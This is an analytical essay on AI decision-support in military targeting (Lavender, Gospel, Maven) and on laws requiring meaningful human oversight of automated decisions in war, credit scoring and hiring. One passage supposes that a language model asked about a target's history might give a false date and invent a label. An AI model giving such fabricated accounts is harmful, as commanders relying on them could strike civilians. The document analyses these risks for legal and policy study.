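The Israeli army rejects this account. In an April 2024 statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. In a longer explanation (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, it calls the claim that its tools select targets on their own "completely false".

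The explanation describes the procedure the army says it follows. A trained analyst identifies each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing from other specialists, and each strike requires its own assessment of expected civilian harm. The analyst may not rely solely on a suggestion from Gospel or on a person's presence in the Lavender database.

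If officers followed these rules, the allegation of a 20-second check is false or describes misconduct. But the army's account mostly covers what the rules require and gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each target in October 2023. Elliott noticed that the army's early replies did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. He suggests that the army is describing how it designed the tools, while the officers are describing how people used them under pressure. That would explain much, but not all, of the disagreement. If the only identity check was the sound of a voice, somebody had set aside a rule that requires analysts to examine the evidence.

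Some of the army's own statements also fit poorly with its description of a simple database. +972 Magazine reports that the head of an intelligence unit's AI centre, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different tool. In November 2023 the army acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a press article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

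The officers' claims have weaknesses too. All six officers are anonymous, and the 20-second figure is one man's estimate of his own habits. The claim that they checked only whether a target was male seems better supported. The magazine attributes it to more than one source, and its reporter, Yuval Abraham, repeated it in the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He also said there that he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. Cox nevertheless urges extreme caution with unnamed sources in stories about targeting. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

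Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Under the army's stated procedure, an analyst must examine each suggestion from Gospel in light of the sources behind it and consult additional sources where relevant. If the sources behind the suggestion share an error, only the additional ones can expose it. So even if the army's account is accurate, catching such errors depends largely on how often analysts decide that another source is relevant.

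### How much time does each target get?

Average review time is the number of reviewer-hours divided by the number of decisions. Ten people deciding 240 cases in 12 hours have an average of 30 minutes per case, or 15 minutes each if two people must review every case. The average can hide large differences between cases, because staff may spend two hours on one difficult target and then approve the next twenty with little scrutiny.

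B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. If he checked 60 at 20 seconds each, the work took him 20 minutes. If he had spent an entire eight-hour shift on it, he could have given each target eight minutes. He probably had other duties, but it seems that the army's protocol, rather than a lack of time, kept the checks so short.

Elliott made a similar calculation for military lawyers. Israel's air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, had estimated that at most 50 lawyers served the relevant command in rotation, and Elliott guessed that perhaps 10 were reviewing targets at any one time. That would give each target about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. Elliott found it implausible that so few people could review targets diligently at that pace, especially in the days after a massacre.

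Seventeen minutes might be enough to review a known rocket-launching site but far too little for a family home. The figure is also uncertain, because it would double with 20 lawyers on duty. Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war, and Cox points out that lawyers don't have to review every file. He calls their review a best practice when there is time, and says that several times, in thousands of such reviews, he raised a concern that prevented civilian deaths.

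The pace of strikes in Gaza fell after the first days but remained high. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023. That is an average of more than 300 a day.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

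A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one strike every 86 seconds. This interval doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a review, because many people work at once and staff had prepared many of the targets earlier. For a fixed site on the standing list that Albergotti's sources described, the hours spent on review include work done long before the war.

Those earlier hours help only with facts that have not changed since. An analyst may have spent a week on the shed nine years ago and described it perfectly. That work is still useful for establishing the shed's position, its construction and its distance from the nearest houses, but it provides no information about the furniture maker. For a question such as who uses a building now, only the time staff have spent on it recently counts, and for an old target that may be close to zero even if its folder is thick.

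### Does automation free time for harder checks?

Defenders of these systems, including the IDF, reply that software takes over the gathering and sorting, leaving people more time to think. In theory, this is a strong argument. If analysis once took only 3 percent of working time, as Drew Cukor recalled, a staff that no longer had to collect anything could handle ten times as many targets and still give each one more than three times as much analysis as before.

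That calculation assumes the staff stays the same size. CSIS also quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. If the older cell had spent Cukor's 3 percent of its time on analysis, that would have equalled the full-time work of 60 people. Twenty people analysing full-time would do a third as much. The 3 percent and the cell sizes come from different settings, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how an army can automate nearly all the drudgery and still have less human analysis per target.

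The reports from Gaza suggest that commanders used the saved time to attack more targets. B. described constant pressure from above to supply them. Another officer defended the reliance on Lavender by saying that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time and that the army should accept the margin of error for junior militants. This is at least a deliberate use of scarce hours, but it directs them to the targets with the greatest military value, which are not necessarily the ones where a mistake is most likely. RUSI's commentary likewise finds that AI could improve targeting but that Israel seems to have used it more for speed than for accuracy.

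Other armies also advertise speed. Human Rights Watch describes Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025. They presented it as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. An army could still use automation to check more carefully, and Cox considers it quite reasonable to think that Israel's technology reduced the danger to civilians. Evidence for that would have to include what staff did with the hours they saved.

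The kind of checking done with the extra time also matters. Suppose automation saves 500 hours on the earlier list of 1,000 targets. If the reviewer spends an extra half hour on each folder, his detection rate might rise from 80 to 95 percent, and the number of errors left would fall from 42 to 40.5. If the staff instead spend two hours per target looking for independent evidence, they can cover only 250 targets. A random 250 would contain about 10 of the hidden errors, and the staff would expose 7 of them, leaving 35 errors in total.

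The staff could expose more hidden errors by choosing the 250 records carefully. If the oldest quarter of the records contained half of the hidden errors, checking those first would expose 14 and leave 28. To choose them, the staff would need to know when somebody last confirmed each record, but a database may show only when somebody last edited it.

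## Does human approval satisfy the law of war when AI supplied the information?

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target, and their approval of the attack doesn't prove that they did. Even lawyers who are comfortable with military AI don't argue that approval alone is enough. The dispute is about what people must do before approving an attack when software has selected or labelled the facts. Some campaigners want armies to stop using software in this way until there are rules for it.

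### Software as a trusted analyst

The most permissive view is that using AI does not change the duty to verify. Wolf notes that Israel, among others, has pointed to the wider targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without AI. On this view, a commander who may rely on a good analyst may also rely on a well-tested system.

Sari provides legal support for part of this, although he writes about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He finds nothing in Article 57 that requires humans to do the verification themselves, so the people who bear the duty can choose what tools to use. In his view, a machine can even satisfy the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Damian Copeland, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, reads words such as "doubt" as referring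 to human thought.

Using AI may itself be a precaution. Wolf applies the duty to the choice between human and AI-assisted classification, and sees no intrinsic reason why the AI-assisted method must produce more false targets. If it produces fewer, an army that owns the software may need a good reason not to use it, so the permissive view may also constrain attackers. Software that compares old and new satellite pictures could have been a feasible precaution at Minab, and if nobody ran it on the school, the Pentagon would have to explain why.

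The comparison with an analyst also has limits. A commander can ask an analyst when she last looked at the furniture maker's shed, and she can admit that she never has. A language model might respond with a false date. A fault in a widely used model can also affect every folder in the building, not just the ones a single analyst handles. People earn trust for particular kinds of work, and a model's reliability at finding lorries likewise doesn't justify trusting it with other tasks.

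The permissive view is probably right that a commander may rely on software, but it doesn't settle how much. That depends on whether anyone has tested the system for the way the commander is using it.

### Checking the system as well as the target

In Völkerrechtsblog's article on Minab, Natali Gbele argues that commanders have a duty to verify the target and to critically assess the AI systems that shaped the intelligence about it. She says having a human present doesn't satisfy this duty if opaque or insufficiently validated systems generated or filtered what the human knows.

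Gbele calls this an expansion of the duty, but it may be closer to an application of it. Commanders already had to assess the reliability of intelligence from other people, and intelligence now also passes through software. Her position and the permissive one therefore differ less over the law than over how much work it requires.

A commander can't examine a neural network before a strike, but could rely on testers, much as a pilot relies on mechanics, who must be competent and report any faults. The testers would need to have tested the system for this use and told the commander where it performs badly. Gbele's account of Minab is conditional, because she doesn't assume that Maven was used there. Testing Maven would not have corrected the school's old label, so the testing she requires adds to the check on the individual target and can't replace it.

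Wolf divides the use of decision support into stages and argues that attackers must take feasible precautions at each, because a mistake at any stage can get civilians killed. Suppose an army decides that lorries carrying ammunition for the enemy are lawful targets. This stage is legal qualification, which Wolf believes humans still do without decision-support systems. The army then chooses how to find the lorries, such as with software that searches drone video, and which features the software should look for, such as night visits to a known depot. The software classifies a grey lorry as a target. Two hours later, a drone has to identify and locate that lorry on a motorway full of grey lorries.

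The legal decision in this example is sound, but the army could still kill a baker who delivers bread to the depot at night. It could also classify one lorry correctly and then hit a different one. A commander who reviews only the final proposal has little chance of noticing either mistake.

Wolf calls night visits a proxy feature because they tend to occur together with whatever makes the lorry a lawful target, but don't themselves make it one. Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. In his hypothetical example, a person who shows all ten features on a list has a 90 percent probability of belonging to an armed group. With nine features, the probability might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70 percent. A feature that counts against membership, such as being a woman, could reduce the probability to 0.1 percent.

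Somebody then has to decide how many features are enough. Wolf imagines a rule that is right 99 percent of the time but finds only half of the group's members. If the group has 1,000 members, the rule marks 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose, to extend his example, that a looser rule is right 90 percent of the time and finds 800 members, while also marking about 89 civilians. The army gains 300 lawful targets but also marks about 84 more civilians. An officer who later approves the names one by one may not know that anyone made this choice.

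Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how often the features pick out the wrong people. Halving the error would spare 100 people in every 1,000 marked if 2 in 10 of those marked are civilians, but only 5 if 1 in 100 are. The law might require a week's delay to install the improvement in the first case but not in the second. If the error rate is extremely high and the operators don't correct it, the attacks might be indiscriminate, and then no military benefit could justify them.

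The approach gives lawyers something to measure, unlike most appeals to human judgement, but it doesn't specify how many days of delay are justified to save a civilian life.

### Can it be reasonable to rely on an opaque source?

Human Rights Watch argues that operators who can't see when a system's inferences are unreliable can't comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. Gbele leaves open whether relying on systems that are hard to examine can satisfy the duty.

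Armies have long relied on sources they can't fully examine. A commander may never learn an informant's name, and a mine-detection dog can't explain why it signals a mine. But the dog's handler can bury test mines, count how many it finds, and learn that it works badly in the heat. Relying on the dog is reasonable because of those tests and because a mistake usually becomes apparent before anyone builds a road on the field.

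Human Rights Watch lists several kinds of opacity. Some opacity is technical, because no human-readable reasoning exists. Users may also know too little about the input data, or about how sensors, models and displays affect one another. Secrecy, company contracts, missing documents, poor training and lack of time can also keep information from them.

Testing can partly make up for technical opacity, as it does with the dog. It helps much less when users don't know what data the system used, since even a flawless summary may describe an old record. An army can reduce the opacity it causes itself by displaying dates and sources or by training its staff. If it could remove an obstacle to a precaution by changing a display setting, it would be hard to call that precaution infeasible.

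Human Rights Watch therefore goes too far if it means that opacity always makes compliance impossible. Article 57 requires feasible effort, and attackers may make that effort with tools nobody fully understands. But the less they can learn about how a system reached its answer, the more they must rely on testing and on evidence from other sources. Human Rights Watch doubts that the tests are good enough, because simulations and trials give only a partial picture and data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

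### Does self-imposed speed count?

According to Human Rights Watch, an attacker can't choose a fast AI-enabled method and then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. The treaty text doesn't clearly settle this, and the usual definition of feasibility makes no exception for circumstances the attacker created.

Human Rights Watch has the better argument about the rule's purpose. If self-imposed haste fully excused weaker checks, an army could reduce its legal duty to check each target by buying software that proposed more targets per hour.

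But haste can have a real military purpose. An army may want to destroy air-defence radars in the first hour of a war, before their crews drive them away or shoot at its pilots. Sari accepts that human involvement could slow an attack so much that the military advantage essentially disappears, and he would not require human involvement in that case. Enemy action also creates some of the time pressure in almost any war, so courts would struggle to determine how much of it had another cause.

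A more useful question is what the attackers would have lost by waiting to strike each target. A radar on a lorry may be gone by the evening. The building in Minab had stood in the same block for years, and the attackers could have struck the rest of the naval compound and left that building for later. A commander would need a stronger reason to hit it in the first hours than keeping a thousand-line target list on schedule.

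The checking might also have taken less work than the size of the list suggests. In the earlier example, 50 analysts could check the oldest quarter of the list in ten hours. It isn't public whether Central Command had 50 analysts to spare, but an army that chooses when to attack can usually start checking earlier.

### Approval as reassurance

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar distinguishes control from judgement. A person has control if she can intervene in time, for example by pressing a button to stop an attack. She exercises judgement if she understands the circumstances well enough to apply the law to them. A system can give her effective control even when she understands too little to exercise judgement.

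Villar argues that when a decision-support system generates target profiles, an officer's approval mainly reassures the public that somebody took care, and she calls the resulting legitimacy illusory. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only while doing so, so the officer has to know what the person is doing now. A profile that a model has built from correlations in telephone and location data doesn't show that. Villar doesn't want to ban AI in warfare, and she accepts systems that only present information for humans to assess.

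According to Human Rights Watch, one of the Israeli officers in the Lavender investigation similarly said he had no added value beyond being a rubber stamp.

Villar's argument is stronger against approvals of that kind than against decision support in general. Human analysts also pass finished profiles up the chain of command, and an officer who can open the evidence behind a machine's profile may learn as much as she would have from a colleague's. Villar's distinction between generating and presenting information is also hard to apply. The description of the shed as an "active repair workshop" looked like a presentation of existing information, but the model had produced the most important word itself.

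Legitimacy and legality can also differ. Staff may have checked a barracks thoroughly, with new pictures and two independent sources, before a tired general signs the order without reading it. The staff's work may still have satisfied the duty to verify, even though his signature adds nothing to the verification. In the opposite case, a general may read every page of a folder that contains one old record and think seriously about the decision. The public might well find his care reassuring even though nobody has checked the building.

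### Should armies stop using AI to recommend targets?

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) say the rules should prevent AI from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. They also say people should have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, and states should disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results.

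Human Rights Watch calls for a similar moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states ensure, among other things, that military systems work at a speed and scale users can mentally handle and that people can trace how those systems produced their outputs.

These policy proposals don't depend on showing that current law already forbids the systems. The campaigners Guyot and Moyes base theirs on the record so far, in which they see a pattern of more attacks with little human evaluation. Some states say that AI could protect civilians, but Guyot and Moyes argue that imagined benefits should not outweigh actual harm. The reports from Gaza support their view, although nobody outside the armies has the figures to compare AI-assisted targeting with what the same staff would have done without it.

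A halt would have stopped the process that the Israeli officers described, in which a machine's rating put people on a list. It might have done less to protect the school in Minab, because people had entered the false label years earlier and the naval compound was probably on a standing list. A halt could still have saved the school if the slower pace had forced planners to leave some targets out or given them time to check.

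The halt that Guyot and Moyes propose would allow an image comparison that reports a new wall and a painted sports field, because it recommends no target. But a commander who called off a strike because of that report might technically breach a ban on using AI as the basis for any targeting decision. The campaigners surely don't intend this, and negotiators could avoid it by wording the restriction to cover software that proposes attacks but not software that flags reasons against them.

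### Rules written for autonomous weapons

Most rules on human judgement in military AI concern weapons. The best-known American one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. As Sari quotes it, the Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

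Under this definition, a cruise missile is not an autonomous weapon if an officer chose its target coordinates, whatever led the officer to choose them. Maven may have supplied the information, but it is not itself a weapon. The Directive's safeguards for autonomous weapons may therefore apply to neither the missile nor Maven. The Pentagon's separate policy that humans select every target does cover such a strike, but an officer can select a target while knowing very little about it.

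The June 2026 draft text from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons has the same gap. It covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by their operator. Some delegations object that a manufacturer could escape the definition by adding a human who approves whatever the machine proposes. Sari considers this concern valid and would read "select" broadly to include identification. That would help with weapons whose operators approve every proposal, but ordinary decision support would remain outside the definition because it applies no force itself.

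Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that the distinction between the two kinds of system can blur in practice. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill someone directly, whereas one by a decision support system causes harm only if a human acts on it. If the human always acts on it, the difference is mostly formal. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: include decision support in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the evidence could justify any of the three.

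According to Sari, the ICRC's position in its 2026 paper on autonomous weapons is that machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Information must stay current up to the launch of the attack, and instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

Sari objects that requiring humans to judge whether each target is lawful can't work for a weapon that finds its own targets. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives onto a match. When its operators launch it, they can decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, but they can't judge the particular radar because nobody has found it yet. If only humans may make that judgement, no such weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC doesn't claim that.

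This objection does not apply to most decision support. The shed's location is known before the commander approves anything, so a person can judge that particular building, and the ICRC's rule is easier to follow here than in the field it was written for. Sari's other objection, that technical and legal work are hard to separate, still applies. When software labels lorries as military vehicles, it describes a picture but also supplies much of the answer to the legal question.

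His four steps of verification also carry over, with a different division of labour:

| Step | Weapon that finds its own target | Decision support for a known target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff before launch, then the weapon's sensors | Staff and software, up to the strike |
| Assessing reliability | Staff set the required confidence, the weapon applies it | Staff, perhaps with scores from the software |
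| Legal decision | Staff, for a category such as hostile radars | Lawyers and commanders, for this building |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon | Staff or crew, shortly before the attack |

Other things being equal, Sari would also require humans to do the work where that is feasible and they can do it with more confidence than the machine. This test applies more strongly to decision support, because a human is already there with a particular target to examine. An army that gives that person no time or means to examine the target forgoes a precaution that it already had someone in place to take.

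### Must lawyers review decision-support software?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon plainly needs such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only informs people needs one. The requirement does not bind the United States as a treaty rule, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

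The argument against a legal review is that staff also plan attacks with maps, telephones and spreadsheets, which nobody considers means of warfare. An argument for review is that software that determines which thousand people an army investigates may affect civilians more than a new type of shell does. Human Rights Watch treats legal review as an important way to find out how a system performs before an attacker depends on it.

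It would make sense to decide whether software needs a weapons review by looking at its function. A tool that summarises cables about overflight rights doesn't need a review, but a tool whose output regularly determines what the army attacks probably should get one, whatever it is called. A state that rejects this would still have duties under Article 57. Gbele suggests that assessing an AI system could fall under either the duty to verify or the duty to take precautions in choosing the means and methods of a particular attack, and neither requires her to settle whether the software is a weapon.

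Even where states carry out a review, it covers the system only as it was on a certain date, and armies replace the models inside. If another language model takes over Claude's work in Maven, an approval based on Claude's behaviour is little evidence of how the new model will behave.

### When does careless verification become a crime?

Because the Rome Statute ordinarily requires intent and knowledge, a breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. This requirement would probably protect an officer who sincerely believed that the Minab school was a naval building, even if he could have found out in five minutes that it was a school.

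Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Additional Protocol I treats wilful attacks on civilians as grave breaches, and in *Galić*, a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. A general who knew that a building might well be a school and bombed it without checking could meet that standard, but he probably would not meet the Rome Statute's.

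A charge of recklessness would depend partly on how specific the reported warnings about old data in Iran were. It would be difficult to support if officers received only a general notice that many records were years old, and much easier if they were warned about this building. The UN mission's finding of a war crime, which rests on a lower standard of proof, doesn't establish what any individual officer knew.

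Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks how automation bias affects such cases. In one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system mistook a British military aircraft for an Iraqi missile and destroyed it. The operators had about a minute to override the system, but they trusted it, partly because they were poorly trained. Coco supposes that the aircraft was civilian. The operators would then be harder to convict if their bias meant that they lacked the required intent, even though their excessive trust contributed to the deaths.

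He contrasts this with an operator who notices the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack proceed. That operator acts intentionally, and the machine's error does not excuse him. Many real cases would fall between the two. Coco cites studies showing that automation bias can be conscious as well as unconscious. An officer who has repeatedly seen Maven pass on old records, and who approves the next one without looking, is harder to excuse than a colleague who never had reason to doubt the system.

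Automation bias can therefore count as a defence or as a fault, depending on the charge. It may defeat a charge that requires intent. But Article 92 of the American military code also punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and a prosecutor could present the same excessive trust as negligence. That would be unfair to a junior officer whose superiors trained him to trust the system and gave him 20 seconds per target. The people who wrote that procedure would be more appropriate defendants, if a prosecutor could show they had a duty to provide for better checks.

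Command responsibility is hard to apply to an honest targeting mistake. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures. Liability therefore requires a crime by someone under his command, even though "should have known" sounds like negligence. If everyone in the chain honestly believed that the school was a naval building, their mistake may not be a crime, and software can't commit one, so the commander may not be liable under Article 28.

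### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible for breaking the law even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, to which the United States is a party, makes a belligerent responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Additional Protocol I contains a similar rule for the states that have joined it. A claim under these rules could concern the combined conduct of the staff who left a record uncorrected, the officials who bought the software and the commanders who set the pace, without having to identify one officer with a guilty mind.

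The state can't pass this responsibility to a machine. The UN draft on autonomous weapons states this expressly for the systems it covers, and there is no good reason to treat a ranked list differently. A contract with Palantir wouldn't remove the state's responsibility either. Companies have their own responsibility to avoid contributing to abuses under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as Human Rights Watch points out, but those principles are not a binding treaty.

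Victims may still find it hard to prove a breach. They would have to show what the attacker knew and what else it could feasibly have found out, and military secrecy and commercial licences can prevent them from getting that evidence. Much of the evidence the Minab families would need is probably in the investigation report that the Pentagon has not released.

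## How do courts and regulators treat human approval outside war?

Outside war, people can often challenge a decision in court, so judges and regulators have had to rule on how much weight to give human approval based on information from software. The leading European ruling concerns a woman in Germany, identified in court papers as OQ, who was refused a loan. The lender turned her down after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her.

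### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA groups people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to calculate a score, which is the probability that a new applicant will repay. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

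That last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Noguera points out in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee took the final decision on the loan. On SCHUFA's account, the only decision was therefore a human one.

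The Court disagreed. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that software calculated it. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the applicant. The German court that referred the case had asked about lenders who "draw strongly" on the score, and it had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22, even though the bank makes its own decision afterwards.

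Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would lose their protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its method because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain the score but be unable to, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it. Under the ruling, an agency may produce such scores only if an exception in Article 22 applies, for example if national law authorises them and provides safeguards.

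A bank employee's review can still matter under the ruling. An employee who regularly looked at payslips and lent to people with poor scores would weaken the claim that the bank draws strongly on the scores. But the Court set no percentage, and how to apply the test in practice is still unclear, according to Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*. Under the same reasoning, the case of the furniture maker's shed would depend on what commanders usually do with buildings that the software labels as active military workshops. If they strike nearly all of them, the label has largely determined the decision before the case reaches the commander.

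In a later case about a Dun & Bradstreet credit check in Austria, the Court gave people a right to a clear explanation of the "procedures and principles" that led from their own data to a particular result, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*. The Court connected this with their right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The explanation can also help catch errors. A woman who learns that a telephone bill recorded as unpaid lowered her score may have the receipt, which neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have known to ask for.

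### "Meaningful human involvement"

Britain has kept much of the GDPR since leaving the EU but has rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers may issue regulations on which cases qualify.

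The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains the term in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment. A person must really be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO contacted believed that they met this standard. Their hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and chose by hand whom to take forward, but the ICO found that in practice many of the decisions were solely automated.

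In one ICO case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the green candidates' answers and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats the decisions on green candidates as having had meaningful human involvement and those on red candidates as having had none, although the same manager signed off on both.

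This is a better test than asking whether the company employs a reviewer, because it applies to each decision. An inspector watching the manager compare the green candidates would see careful work, but the people the ranking harmed are further down the list, where she hardly looks. The ICO also doesn't count the specialists who designed the tool, because they finished their work before the candidates applied and can't change an individual result.

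According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft guidance calls for a trained reviewer to act before the decision applies, and occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. It plans to base a statutory code on the guidance, and acknowledges in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations have applied the concept inconsistently.

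An employer who fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the British reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer can often leave the decision to software if it informs candidates and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for human review, unless sensitive data such as health records are involved. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this later "intervention" from "involvement" during the decision, and says neither may be a token gesture.

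The Act is less demanding of the police and the intelligence services, whose work is often secret. Police forces face a similar test of meaningful involvement, but they may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security or an ongoing investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is exempt from the rules on automated decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every item on a list without reading it has had that opportunity, so the Act may accept the approval even though it would reject the same approval from a hiring manager.

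### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law is mostly used after a decision to check whether a person really made it, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to ensure beforehand that a person will be able to. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk and the setting. High-risk systems include many tools for policing, hiring, welfare and asylum.

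Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, or stop the system altogether. The article explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

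Awareness may be the weakest of these requirements, since general warnings about errors did little to help reviewers in the experiments described earlier. The power to override is more useful, but only to someone with a reason to use it. An asylum official who can override the system has no reason to do so if she doesn't know that the summary in front of her is false.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is one of the few rules that specify how many people must check an AI's output. It should catch many of the mistakes that a tired or careless officer would make alone. It helps less when the right person isn't in the database and both officers see the same plausible but wrong match. EU or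 national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can cause someone to lose their liberty, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

Another exception exempts a system on the high-risk list from the obligations if it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. This is sensible for software that sorts files by date. But the Court in the SCHUFA case warned against treating a score as mere preparation for somebody else's decision, and a summary that leaves out half of an applicant's story may influence the outcome as much as a score does.

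These obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could use a targeting system that failed every requirement in Article 14 without breaching the Act, though it would still have to comply with the law of war.

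### What oversight takes for granted

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, looked at the assumptions behind such rules in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper describes beliefs about human oversight that the EDPS considers too optimistic and illustrates them with systems that went wrong, some of which did not use AI. It offers no legal interpretation.

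The Supervisor advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This contradicts the belief that a decision isn't automated as long as a person supervises it. The paper cites an audit of Viogén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases.

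The figure is worrying but hard to interpret without knowing how often Viogén was right. Suppose it was right in 95 cases out of 100. An officer who caught all five errors would agree with it 95 times, and so would an officer who overruled it five times at random. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to find out what happened in the five cases each officer overruled, which takes much more work than counting approvals.

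Supervisors may also be unable to use the authority they formally have. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees sent them without a proper review.

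The Polish and Australian staff are not good examples of automation bias in the ordinary sense. An adviser may recognise that the software has put a single mother in the wrong category but leave her there because a manager has forbidden the change. Training the adviser to be sceptical would not solve this problem. The Supervisor adopts four conditions from Sterz and other researchers that account for it. The reviewer needs a technical means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system and intentions that fit the job. Oversight can fail if any of these is missing.

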